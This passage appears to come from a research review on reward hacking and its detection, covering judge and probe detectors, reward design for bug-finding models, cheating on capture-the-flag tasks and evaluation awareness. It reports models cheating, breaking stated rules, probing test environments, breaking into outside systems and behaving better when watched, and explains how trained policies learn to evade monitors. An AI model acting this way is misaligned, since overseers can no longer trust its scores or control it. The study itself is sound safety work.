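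The judges often cleared a hack because the user in the session had accepted the work. Misleading comments affect vulnerability detectors similarly, since in both cases reassuring text influences the verdict more than the code does. The judges were much better at naming mechanical hacks, such as changed tests, than hacks that depend on context, such as the misuse of a tool.

Sometimes the judge doesn't have enough information. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a judge that had the task, the agent's actions and the final result, but not the evaluation system's records. On a sample of 40 runs, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. If an agent changes a configuration file, for example, it may be repairing the build or switching off a test, and the judge may need the grader's code to tell which. A vulnerability detector that is given only one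 function has a similar problem.

### How the labels are made

A detector's score also depends on who decided what counts as a hack. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on agents that learn games, navigation and simulated movement. A later version has a title about "evaluator stress tests". One detector compares the agent's reward with its performance on the true objective, and another looks for unusual sequences of actions. Together, the detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, for an F1 of 80%.

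Those figures come from 2,156 training episodes that three experts labelled, 21.3% of them as hacks. Flagging every episode would give an F1 of 35%, and a random forest, a standard classifier, reached 60%, so the six detectors improved on both. The detectors themselves labelled another 13,091 episodes by vote. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and leave those episodes out of their accuracy figures.

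A more serious limit is that two of the six detectors need the true objective, which the researchers had experts define for every environment. A developer who could compute the true objective for each run could use it as the reward.

Jiang and colleagues found that their first labels had left out many hacks. A judge had examined only runs that passed the visible tests or changed them. A later audit of the other runs added 8,413 shortcuts, about a quarter of those in the final dataset. Most were failed attempts, such as hard-coded answers that didn't pass. A detector trained on the first labels would have learned to classify these attempts as honest.

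### Surface features and unfamiliar hacks

On BigVul, a classifier that only counted words performed nearly as well as the best vulnerability detectors. Hack detectors need similar baselines, and Jiang and colleagues included several, including a classifier based on word frequencies and a rule that flags any edited test file. When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts involved editing them. The rule would therefore catch nearly all of those shortcuts without examining the solution, but its usefulness depends on how often honest runs also edit the tests.

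Their best detector had an average AUC of 0.997, but it combined activations with simple features of the final files, such as whether values from the visible tests appear in the code. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the activations contribute.

The detector in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* had a clearer opportunity to learn a shortcut. The 2026 study trained it on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on hacks and the other on ordinary instructions. Jiang and colleagues point out that each output was labelled by the version that produced it, not by what the output did. The detector could therefore score well by recognising the version. Testing it on honest outputs from the hacking version would help rule this out.

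Detectors also need testing on kinds of hack that were absent from their training data. Quan and colleagues came close to this by training a detector on all but one source and testing it on the one left out. Training improved the average AUC on five of the six sources. But two sources can contain the same kind of hack, so the detector may have already trained on the kinds of hack it was tested on.

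*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) separated the kinds of hack more clearly. A detector trained on flattery, where the model agrees with the user to please them, also worked on needlessly long answers, and vice versa, but detecting hacks in code required separate training data. A proposed next step is to divide code hacks by mechanism, for instance by training a detector on hacks that use lookup tables and testing it on hacks that overwrite test files. The two Qwen models in Countdown-Code show how much a detector could miss if it learned only one mechanism.

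### A paired test for hack detectors

The paired test was the strictest check on vulnerability detectors. A version for hack detectors would pair each hacked solution with an honest one that differs from it as little as possible. For example, the hacked run might delete a failing test and the honest run might add a missing one. A detector that flags any edit to the tests would get no credit for this pair, because it would flag the honest run too.

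Choosing the honest twin can be difficult. The smallest repair to the lookup table changes only its last line:

```python
# hacked
return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)

# repaired
return answers.get(tuple(xs), reference(xs))
```

The repaired function returns the correct median for every non-empty list, so it does the task. But it still contains a table of test answers, which Jiang and colleagues would count as a shortcut. They found 150 runs in which the model took a shortcut but passed the hidden tests, nearly always by adding special cases to a program that already worked. Before building the pairs, testers therefore have to decide whether they want to detect wrong solutions or attempts to cheat.

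Existing tests come close to this. Jiang and colleagues compare hacked and honest attempts at the same problem, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising problems that are easy to hack. But the two attempts can still differ in many other ways, such as length and style. HackBench would be a good source of closer pairs, because each record with an inserted hack has an original without it.

Nobody appears to have run the full paired test on a reward hacking detector. The test should report all four outcomes, so that readers can compare each detector with the null model that flags at random. Until someone runs it, we can't tell from high scores on ordinary datasets whether a detector responds to the hack or to something that tends to accompany it.

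### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector that passed all these checks could raise mostly false alarms, because hacks are often rare. Let *π* be the share of runs that are hacks, *d* the share of hacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest runs that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose 1% of runs are hacks, and the detector catches 90% of them and flags 5% of honest runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are hacks and 9,900 are honest. The detector flags 90 hacks and 495 honest runs, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

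Most flags from published detectors would also be false alarms if hacks were rare. When Shihab and colleagues tested their detectors, about one episode in five was a hack, and 78.4% of flagged episodes were hacks. If only 1% of episodes were hacks and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 12%. Quan and colleagues tested language models as judges and found false-alarm rates from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. If 1% of episodes were hacks, only about 31% of Gemini's flags and 3% of GPT-5 Nano's would be correct, even if both models caught every hack.

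Gabor and colleagues also cite figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. METR's judge missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. If both rates apply to these runs, the judge caught 15 hacks and wrongly flagged about 35 honest runs.

A developer could require two judges to agree before acting on a flag. If each had the error rates in the first example and their mistakes were independent, both would flag 81 hacks and about 25 honest runs, so about three quarters of the shared flags would be right. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. On TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues found that the three best judges had low scores but agreed with one another on about 91% of sessions, so a second judge may add much less than the calculation suggests.

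Low precision wastes the time of whoever checks the flags, and people who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags too. Anyone who reports a detector's score on a benchmark where half of the examples are hacks should therefore also report its false-alarm rate on ordinary honest work.

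## Reward hacking seen in bug-finding tasks

Developers also train and score models on finding bugs, and models sometimes game those tasks. Bug-finding could therefore be a testbed for reward hacking. Running a program can often show whether a claimed bug is real, so researchers may be able to catch hacks there with less effort than in work that only an expert can judge.

### When "not vulnerable" pays better

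In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about code before deciding whether it contains a security flaw. The model first learned to imitate correct answers from two larger "teacher" models. The researchers then tried to improve it with GRPO, using examples that the teachers had got wrong. The reward had four levels:

1. The highest went to answers that recognised a flaw and named its type, such as a buffer overflow.
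2. An intermediate reward went to answers that recognised the flaw but not its type.
3. Wrong answers earned less.
4. Answers in the wrong format earned the least.

This training made the model worse. It labeled code as safe more often and missed far more flaws. Nie and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but they did not test that explanation and left the design of a better reward to future work.

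The paper ranks the rewards without giving their sizes, but a simple calculation shows how such a design can favour "not vulnerable". Let a wrong answer earn 0, the best answer 1, and a recognised flaw with the wrong type *b*. Assume that correctly calling safe code safe also earns 1, since there is no type to name. If the code is vulnerable with probability *v*, and the model names the type of a real flaw correctly with probability *t*, the expected rewards are

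$$E[\text{not vulnerable}] = 1 - v, \qquad E[\text{vulnerable}] = v\,\big(t + (1-t)\,b\big).$$

"Not vulnerable" therefore pays better whenever

$$v < \frac{1}{1 + t + (1-t)\,b}.$$

Suppose half of the code is vulnerable, the model gets the type right one time in five, and *b* is 0.5. Answering "not vulnerable" then earns 0.5 on average, and answering "vulnerable" earns 0.3. Reporting a flaw earns more on average only if the model is more than 62.5% sure that there is one. This threshold would be 50% if *b* were 1 and 83% if *b* were 0. Training on examples that the teachers had failed on probably strengthened the incentive to answer "not vulnerable", because *t* is low on hard examples.

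Nie and colleagues also blame groups in which every answer is wrong, since GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal. If a model flags a given flaw 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be "not vulnerable" 66% of the time. On a safe function where six answers are right and two raise false alarms, the right answers each get an advantage of 0.58 and the false alarms get −1.73. Training on safe functions then pushes the model towards "not vulnerable", and training on vulnerable functions often does nothing to counter this.

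This explanation works only if the training data includes safe functions. On a vulnerable function, reporting a flaw never earns less reward than missing it, even if the reported type is wrong.

If a model always answers "not vulnerable", no single answer looks like a hack, because that answer is correct for safe code. The paired test reveals the pattern, because the model labels both versions in every pair safe, even though one is vulnerable.

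### Rewards that ask for the reason

Li, Yu and Wang (2026) compared four rewards for the same task in *From SFT to RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, together with related code such as the functions that these functions call.

| What the reward checks | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Whether the yes-or-no answer is right | Worse than the starting model |
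| Whether the type of flaw is right | Nearly everything called safe |
| Whether a judge accepts the explanation of the cause | Stable improvement |
| Type, location and explanation, under a rubric for each example | Faster improvement, at a higher cost |

The second reward was +1 for the right type and −1 otherwise, which favours the same answers as *b* = 0 in the calculation above. In a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers, the model correctly flagged 138 flaws but named the right type for only 16 of them (11.6%). With *t* at 0.116, reporting a flaw has the higher expected reward only if the model is at least about 90% sure there is one, so the calculation predicts the collapse.

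The yes-or-no reward has a fair threshold of 50%, but a lucky guess gets the full reward. Li and colleagues think this reward reinforced faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. Naming the right type doesn't guarantee good reasoning either, since nine of the 16 answers that did so gave the wrong cause.

*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same collapse and a similar remedy. A wrong verdict earns −0.4, while a correct one earns 0.4, plus up to 0.2 for locating the relevant code and up to 0.4 for explaining it. On repaired code, the model has to explain how the repair prevents the flaw, so an unexplained "safe" earns only 0.4 out of 1. GRPO-style training then favours explained answers over unexplained ones.

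VULPO also multiplies rewards and penalties on vulnerable code by a weight *w*. In the simple case with *b* = 0, this lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + *wt*), so a weight of 1/*t* would bring it back to 50%. A much larger weight would encourage false alarms, and the researchers found that too large a weight hurt performance.

The two papers share three authors, a base model and many of their comparison figures, so they don't independently confirm each other. The table shows their results, in percent, on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code.

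| Model | Correct pairs | Both versions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 7.5 | 87.6 |
| After imitating a teacher | 15.0 | 79.7 |
| Trained with a yes-or-no reward | 11.5 | 85.5 |
| Trained with a rubric for each example | 21.1 | 68.9 |
| VULPO | 22.6 | 65.8 |

The richer rewards helped, but even the best model judged both versions safe in about two thirds of the pairs. Most of the improvement came without the special weights, since VULPO's training got 19.9% of pairs correct without them. Weighting vulnerable code more heavily raised this only to 20.6%, and adding extra weight on difficult examples raised it to 22.6%.

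Asking for reasons makes a language-model judge part of the grader, and a weak judge would bring back much of the problem the new reward was meant to solve. When the researchers checked 400 verdicts by hand, they found that GPT-4.1 mini had made 59 mistakes, mostly by accepting answers that named a similar flaw but explained it wrongly, while GPT-OSS-120B, the judge they used in training, had made one.

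### Crashes that come from the harness

A developer could instead reward a model for producing an input that crashes the program, so answering "not vulnerable" would earn nothing. But a crash isn't always caused by a bug in the program under test.

Many fuzzing targets are libraries, which don't run on their own. A fuzzer reaches them through a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls to the library. If the harness misuses the library, the library can crash even though its code is correct.

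*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video library libaom. A model-written harness let one input byte choose between two image formats but always reserved memory for the smaller one. When the byte selected the larger format, libaom read past the end of the image. The crash occurred several calls deep inside the library, and PromeFuzz, a tool that generates harnesses and checks their crashes with a language model, misclassified it as a bug in libaom.

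Such false reports can far outnumber real ones. In tests on 20 libraries, Lyu and colleagues found that only 0.32% of PromeFuzz's reports were real bugs. Their own system examines the program's memory when it crashes, and 102 of its 128 reports were real. An older system, *CKGFuzzer* (2024), classified 168 of its 199 distinct crashes as misuse by the harness, a category that also included unclear cases.

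Most of these crashes are better described as mistakes than as reward hacks, because the studies didn't train models to produce crashes. But if a developer rewarded a model for the number of crashes, each of these harnesses would wrongly earn reward, and training would make similar ones more likely.

Some of the harnesses in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) are closer to the lookup table. Language models wrote a harness for a given function and received the error messages if it failed to compile. In more than 10 of 56 harnesses, the model made up function definitions to get past the compiler. If the made-up function is the one under test, the fuzzer runs the model's substitute instead of the real code. The researchers added a check that reads the harness and rejects such definitions.

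Other checks can run before fuzzing starts. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attack its own harness with inputs chosen to expose mistakes, such as calling functions in the wrong order. These checks stopped 58 crashes caused by harnesses. The team reported 42 bugs, of which maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. The system also found 53 faults in 586 harnesses already in use at OSS-Fuzz, so people make these mistakes too. Repairing the faults uncovered a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that was over 25 years old.

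If a bug has already been fixed, a simpler check is to run the crashing input on the library before and after the fix. The tester counts the input only if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't. The faulty libaom harness would fail this check because it would crash with both versions. But a model that also writes the harness could make it read the library's version number and crash only on the old one, so the tester should supply the harness.

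### Coverage without bugs

Coverage is already an unreliable guide to bugs, and rewarding it creates a different problem, because a harness can get credit for a function without testing all the code that depends on it. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the compression library zlib that calls the main compression function, so a tool that counts functions marks it as covered. But the harness never sets an optional file header, so the code that handles the header's extra data never runs, whatever input the fuzzer supplies.

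A harness may reach the code that contains a bug but fail to detect the bug. *How Effective Are They?* (2023) compared model-written harnesses with those in OSS-Fuzz for 78 library functions. The model-written harnesses mostly reached similar or better coverage, but none contained an oracle for wrong results, while the OSS-Fuzz harnesses did for 15 of the functions. For zlib, such an oracle could compress some data, decompress it and check that the result matches the original. Leaving out this check would barely lower coverage, so rewarding coverage does little to train a model to include it.

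### Cheating on security challenges

The largest of these studies of cheating, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 finished models rather than models in training. The study, done for the security company Dreadnode, used 23 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a deliberate weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called the flag. The models had web search, and solutions to many old challenges are online.

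The researchers ran every challenge with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the surrounding system. The third listed the forbidden actions and warned that taking any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Instructions | Passes | Passes with cheating | Share of passes with cheating | Attempts with any cheating | Attempts solved without cheating |
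|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 | 37.1% | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Rule | 204 | 30 | 14.7% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Rule and warning | 185 | 11 | 5.9% | 8.5% | 34.4% |

The middle row leaves out one model whose run was invalid. Without a rule, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. With the strictest instructions, eight still passed at least one challenge by cheating.

Nearly all the cheating without a rule (the 37.1%) involved web search, which the instructions had not forbidden and for which the researchers had supplied a tool. They ignored searches for general techniques and counted only searches for a particular challenge or its solution, though some people would still call those resourceful rather than cheating. The 5.9% is better evidence of rule-breaking, and in seven runs the model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

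Different definitions also help explain why earlier audits of the same benchmark found much less cheating, in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis and colleagues included failed attempts and counted a search as cheating even if it found nothing.

The models often cheated on challenges they could have solved. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without a rule, but only eight of them without cheating. With the simple rule, it solved 20 without cheating. This increase is too large to be chance alone, but many of the smaller differences between models could be. Each model tried each challenge once per set of instructions, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four challenges.

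Rules worked much better against web search than against looking for the flag in the model's own working environment. Web search attempts fell from 161 without a rule to 25 with the strictest instructions, while attempts to probe the environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models probed the environment only when the strictest instructions forbade it. Part of this could be chance, but a developer can't rely on instructions to protect an answer that the model can reach.

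The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in its security tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

Reward hacking can affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on an exploit-writing benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and took the benchmark's answers (OpenAI, 2026). For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack requests.

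### How useful the testbed is

The main advantage of bug-finding tasks is that researchers can settle many claims by running code. Public datasets contain thousands of repaired flaws, some with an input that triggers the crash. Researchers could train a model with a deliberately weak reward, such as one that counts any crash, then check whether its inputs crash the code before the repair but not after. This would show when the reward stops matching real success, and would produce labelled examples of hacks the model found itself, unlike the planted hacks used to test detectors.

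But execution doesn't catch all cheating. In the Dreadnode study, a stolen flag was identical to an honestly earned one, so the automatic check accepted both. To find the cheating, Kouremetis and colleagues had to examine the models' actions with a language-model judge, a pattern search and human reviewers. Coding tasks have the same problem when a model copies a fix from a project's history.

The tasks are also narrow. Crashes are good evidence of memory errors in C and C++ libraries, but many other flaws never cause a crash. A detector that catches reward hacking in faulty harnesses might not catch it in a badly tested web service or a misleading research report.

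Security prompts may encourage rule-breaking. They ask a model to break into something, so the model has to work out which systems it is allowed to attack. AISI notes that its tasks ask models to hack "but only within limits". A model that attacks the test environment may have misread those limits. Making a model refuse less often for a test could add to the problem. Cheating rates from these tests therefore may not apply to ordinary programming.

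But security prompts aren't necessary for this behaviour, since Gui found models searching for hidden answers in ordinary coding tasks. To measure how much the prompts contribute, researchers could put the same readable answer file in matched security and programming tasks, with the same rule against opening it. The Dreadnode study couldn't make this comparison because all 23 of its tasks were security challenges.

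## A target that learns from its detector

The last premise of the argument for transfer is that the target stays the same while a tester works on it. This is true of a policy only when it isn't being trained. If a hack detector's verdicts affect the reward, the policy also changes in response to the detector.

### Fuzzing a frozen policy

Researchers already fuzz policies that control simulated robots and vehicles. Instead of a file, the input is a starting situation, such as the terrain in front of a robot or the positions of other cars. The fuzzer mutates a situation, runs the policy in it until the episode ends, and saves the situation if the policy fails.

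*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares five fuzzers of this kind with random testing on three tasks: getting an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth, walking a two-legged robot across rough ground, and driving a car through city traffic. The paper counts a fall, a collision or a failure to arrive in time as a crash.

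Some generated situations are impossible, so failing in them reveals nothing about the policy. The researchers therefore used differential testing, with a second, independently trained policy as the reference. They ran both policies in the same situation and counted the first policy's crash only if the second succeeded.

Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every run five times. MDPFuzz, a fast fuzzer with light guidance, found the most crashes on all three tasks. On the walking task it found 11,945, compared with 8,026 for random testing, which beat the other four fuzzers. One of those four, SeqDivFuzz, found 97 crashes. It spent so long measuring coverage that it ran only about 7,400 tests, compared with about 445,000 for random testing. As with NEUZZ, the time spent on clever guidance often outweighed its benefit. Guidance helped more on the driving task, where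 66 numbers describe each situation and three of the five fuzzers beat random testing.

The crash totals overstate the number of separate faults, because the study counts two crashes as different if they start or unfold differently. On the driving task, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into only two groups of similar behaviour. The seeds that led to crashes also barely overlapped between fuzzers, so a policy that survives one fuzzer may fail quickly against another.

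A programmer can't fix a policy's crashes by editing a few lines of code, as in ordinary software, so Kang and colleagues retrained the walking policy on the crashes from one fuzzer at a time, then ran all the fuzzers again. When they used the crashes from QDFuzz, that fuzzer found 42% fewer crashes afterward, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found so few, improved the policy against every fuzzer. Vulnerability detectors trained on one kind of edit had similar trouble with other kinds. Because repairing a policy can invalidate earlier test results, the developer has to run all the tests again after each repair.

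### Why gaming is harder to find than a crash

Gaming, unlike a collision, has no obvious symptom, and some fuzzers would direct their search away from it. Kang and colleagues describe AgentFuzz, which labels an episode a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold. The robot arm that turned over the Lego block earned a high reward, so AgentFuzz would count the episode as a success.

A second policy wouldn't necessarily help either. If developers trained it on the same flawed reward, it might also turn the block over, and the two policies' behavior would match. A fuzzer could search for unusually high rewards instead, but it would find excellent work as well as gaming, and the tester would still need an oracle to tell them apart.

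The same study gives another reason why crashes are easier to detect. The researchers trained a classifier to predict a fall from 25 steps of the robot's movements. It was usually more than 95% accurate, even on crashes found by a fuzzer that had supplied none of its training data. A robot that is about to fall probably moves in much the same way whatever caused the fall. Reward hacks such as using a lookup table and overwriting a test file have much less in common.

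A tester can still use a fuzzer's search on a frozen language model. The fuzzer could vary the wording of a task, the number of visible tests or the files that the model can edit, and estimate how often the model hacks under each condition. To recognize a hack, the tester needs a separate oracle, such as an environment with planted hacks.

### Penalties for hacking

Training can undermine a detector in four ways. The policy may start to produce outputs unlike those in the detector's tests, or use more of the hacks the detector misses. It may switch to another hack when one no longer increases its reward. It may also learn to behave differently in situations that look like tests.

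Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on training against detectors, reported in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments, using ten random seeds for each setup.

In the coding environment, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the submitted code defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the grader's and determines whether the solution passes. In the medical environment, the model can earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third environment, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts.

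In *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 report on an earlier version of the experiment, Qwen3-4B tried the coding hack of overwriting the function in only 0.09% of its answers before training. The model learned the hack in every run without protection, usually within 80 to 100 steps.

Wong and colleagues tried two ordinary detectors in the coding environment. One was a probe they had trained to recognise deception in unrelated text. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, working from a description of the environment that didn't mention the loophole. A flagged answer lost 3 points, as many as it could earn by passing the tests.

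In most runs, the model still learned to hack. With the judge, it ended up slightly better at coding than before training, and with the probe slightly worse. Both were far worse at coding than a model trained without the loophole.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported a related problem with judges that read a model's written reasoning. Penalising the hacks a judge found could teach the model to obscure its reasoning without stopping the hacking. In the newer experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning, so the detectors could use only its answers and activations.

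### When hacking stops paying

A detector doesn't have to catch every hack. It has to make hacking pay less than honest work. In the coding environment, code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3. Let *d* be the share of hacks that the detector flags, *f* the share of honest attempts that it flags, and *s* the share of honest attempts that pass. The average rewards are

$$E[\text{hack}] = 3.5 - 3d, \qquad E[\text{try}] = 0.5 + 3s - 3f.$$

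Wong and colleagues found that honest attempts passed about 35% of the time when hacking began to rise sharply. At that pass rate, with a detector that is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest work, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a hack. The honest attempt earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, and the hack earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8.

Setting the two formulas equal shows that honest work pays better whenever

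$$d - f > 1 - s,$$

which here means a gap of more than 65 percentage points between the two flag rates. The table applies the formulas to two simulated detectors and to the two ordinary ones, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Detector | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Honest work flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
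| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Even before the policy had adapted to the probe, the probe caught too few hacks for honest work to earn more reward than hacking. This is enough to explain the probe's failure. The judge was close to the point where the two would earn equal reward, and it should have done much better than the simulated detector with 70% accuracy. In training, however, the simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones, and the model coded at least as well.

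### Random errors leave nothing to learn

The simulated detectors flipped correct labels at random, so no feature of an answer could predict a mistake. A real detector repeats its mistakes on similar answers.

Suppose all 16 answers in a group are hacks, and the detector misses two. Those two earn 3.5 and the other 14 earn 0.5. GRPO gives the two an advantage of about 2.65 and the others −0.38. If the errors are random, every kind of hack is equally likely to be missed, and each kind's advantage averages out to zero over many groups. If the detector always misses one kind, that kind gets the large positive advantage every time. It soon makes up most of the hacks, and the detector, which caught 14 out of 16 at first, now catches very few.

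The judge's errors had this kind of pattern. It was more likely to miss hacks that came with certain reassuring explanations, and some of these explanations became several times more common in runs with the judge's penalty than in runs without it. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, although the judge did not change.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which judge would work. The judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B started with about the same accuracy (85% and 86%), but Qwen3-4B solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason first helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

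Random errors aren't always better than patterned ones. In the 2025 version of the experiment, a probe that was 80% accurate during training prevented hacking in all three runs, while hacking occurred in one of three runs with a simulated detector that was 90% accurate. However, the probe had been trained on examples of the same hack, and the runs were half as long. The probe may also have flagged behaviour that tends to come before a hack, in which case some of its false alarms were useful.

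Expected reward doesn't fully explain the results either, because hacking should still have increased it with the 70% detector. That detector may have been relatively successful because random penalties add noise to the reward, which slows the learning of every behaviour, including hacks.

### A probe reads what training changes

Training also changes the activations that a probe reads, so the policy can lower the probe's score without writing anything different.

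Wong and colleagues measured this by running the same answers through the trained model and the original one and comparing the probe's scores. In runs with the probe penalty, the answers first shifted towards hacks that the probe had always tended to miss. Once hacking was common, the activations began to change as well. By the end, the probe scored the trained model's activations an average of 0.24 lower than the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model received only the reward and had no direct access to the probe.

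The shift was mostly confined to the penalised layer. Probes at five depths were trained on the same data, but only one affected the reward. Its score fell substantially and a nearby probe's score fell somewhat, while the other three scores didn't fall. A developer might therefore keep a probe at another depth out of the reward and use it as a check. The experiment never penalised several layers at once, so it is unclear whether they would all shift together.

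False alarms can cause the same shift. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started hacking, but the probe flagged about 60% of its answers at first. By step 400, the activations had shifted and the flags had nearly stopped. The probe became more accurate, since all its flags had been wrong. But a developer who saw the flags disappear could easily have concluded that the penalty had stopped the model from hacking.

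### Stronger penalties, filters and easier tasks

A heavier penalty looks better under the break-even formula, because raising it from 3 to 6 points per flag lowers the required gap between the two flag rates from 65 to 32.5 percentage points. Wong and colleagues found that stronger detector signals suppressed more hacking but also came with larger shifts in the activations.

Heavy penalties can also make an honest attempt less rewarding than no attempt. A program that compiles but doesn't try to solve the problem gets a reward of 0.5 if the detector doesn't flag it. With a 6-point penalty, an honest attempt averages 1.55 − 6*f*, which falls below 0.5 when *f* exceeds 17.5%. Something similar happened when the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score, so that nearly every answer lost some reward. At double weight, 40% of these runs collapsed into worthless answers, which Wong and colleagues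 count as another way of evading the detector.

A gentler option is to drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In runs with a probe, this stopped the activations from shifting, although the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed.

A filter can fail even with perfect labels. When the researchers removed every true hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. They counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the test function and didn't solve the problem, so answers that overwrote the function but did solve the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward. This made overwriting more common, and it eventually spread to problems the model couldn't solve. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, perfect labels used as a penalty kept hacking near zero.

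Easier problems make hacking less likely by raising *s*, the share of honest attempts that pass. Without a detector, the model hacked in all ten runs on the hardest set of problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average on the easiest set.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in the other two environments. They made the detectors more sensitive, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, chose a more capable judge, and used the probes as filters. In the medical environment, both kinds of detector then reduced hacking to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge lowered the hack rate by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe lowered it by only 9.

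### New outputs and other hacks

The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in the data used to check it beforehand, but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking rose sharply in training. The policy's response to the probe may explain some of the drop, but some may have happened anyway because the policy went on to write biographies unlike those in the earlier data.

A detector can thus become outdated even if it doesn't affect the reward. The remedy is to collect fresh outputs during training, label some by hand and measure the detector's error rates again. Labelling only the flagged outputs would leave out the hacks the detector misses.

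When a developer blocks one hack, the policy may also turn to another. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments that told models not to cheat, rather than training them not to. When Kouremetis and colleagues forbade cheating in security challenges, the cheating that remained shifted towards the test environment, and four models cheated more with the strictest instructions than without any.

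Wong and colleagues couldn't measure a switch between unrelated hacks because each of their environments had a single loophole. Still, the policy exploited the coding environment's loophole in several ways. Some answers defined a test function that did nothing, while others checked only the easy examples from the problem statement. A detector that caught only one of these methods would have left the others available. To find out whether training causes switching, researchers could put two known loopholes in one environment, penalise the first and record how often the policy uses the second.

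### Cheating that depends on the test

The hardest change to detect is one that makes the policy behave differently when it seems to be under test. An image viewer processes a file the same way whether a fuzzer or a user opens it, but a language model can respond to clues in its prompt about who is watching.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment on this. It used a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat so that testers can see whether it does. In one version, a line at the start of the prompt told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

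This is a metamorphic test of the policy because the added line leaves the task unchanged, so an honest model should behave the same with and without it. The author calls the result "very tentative". It comes from a few days' work on one environment, and the line was chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The line could also work as a reminder to behave well, much like the rules against cheating in the security challenges.

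A second observation in the post supports the worry about honeypots. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across the author's benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a weak grader. If the model can recognise honeypots, its score on them will make it look more honest than it is elsewhere.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report says little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

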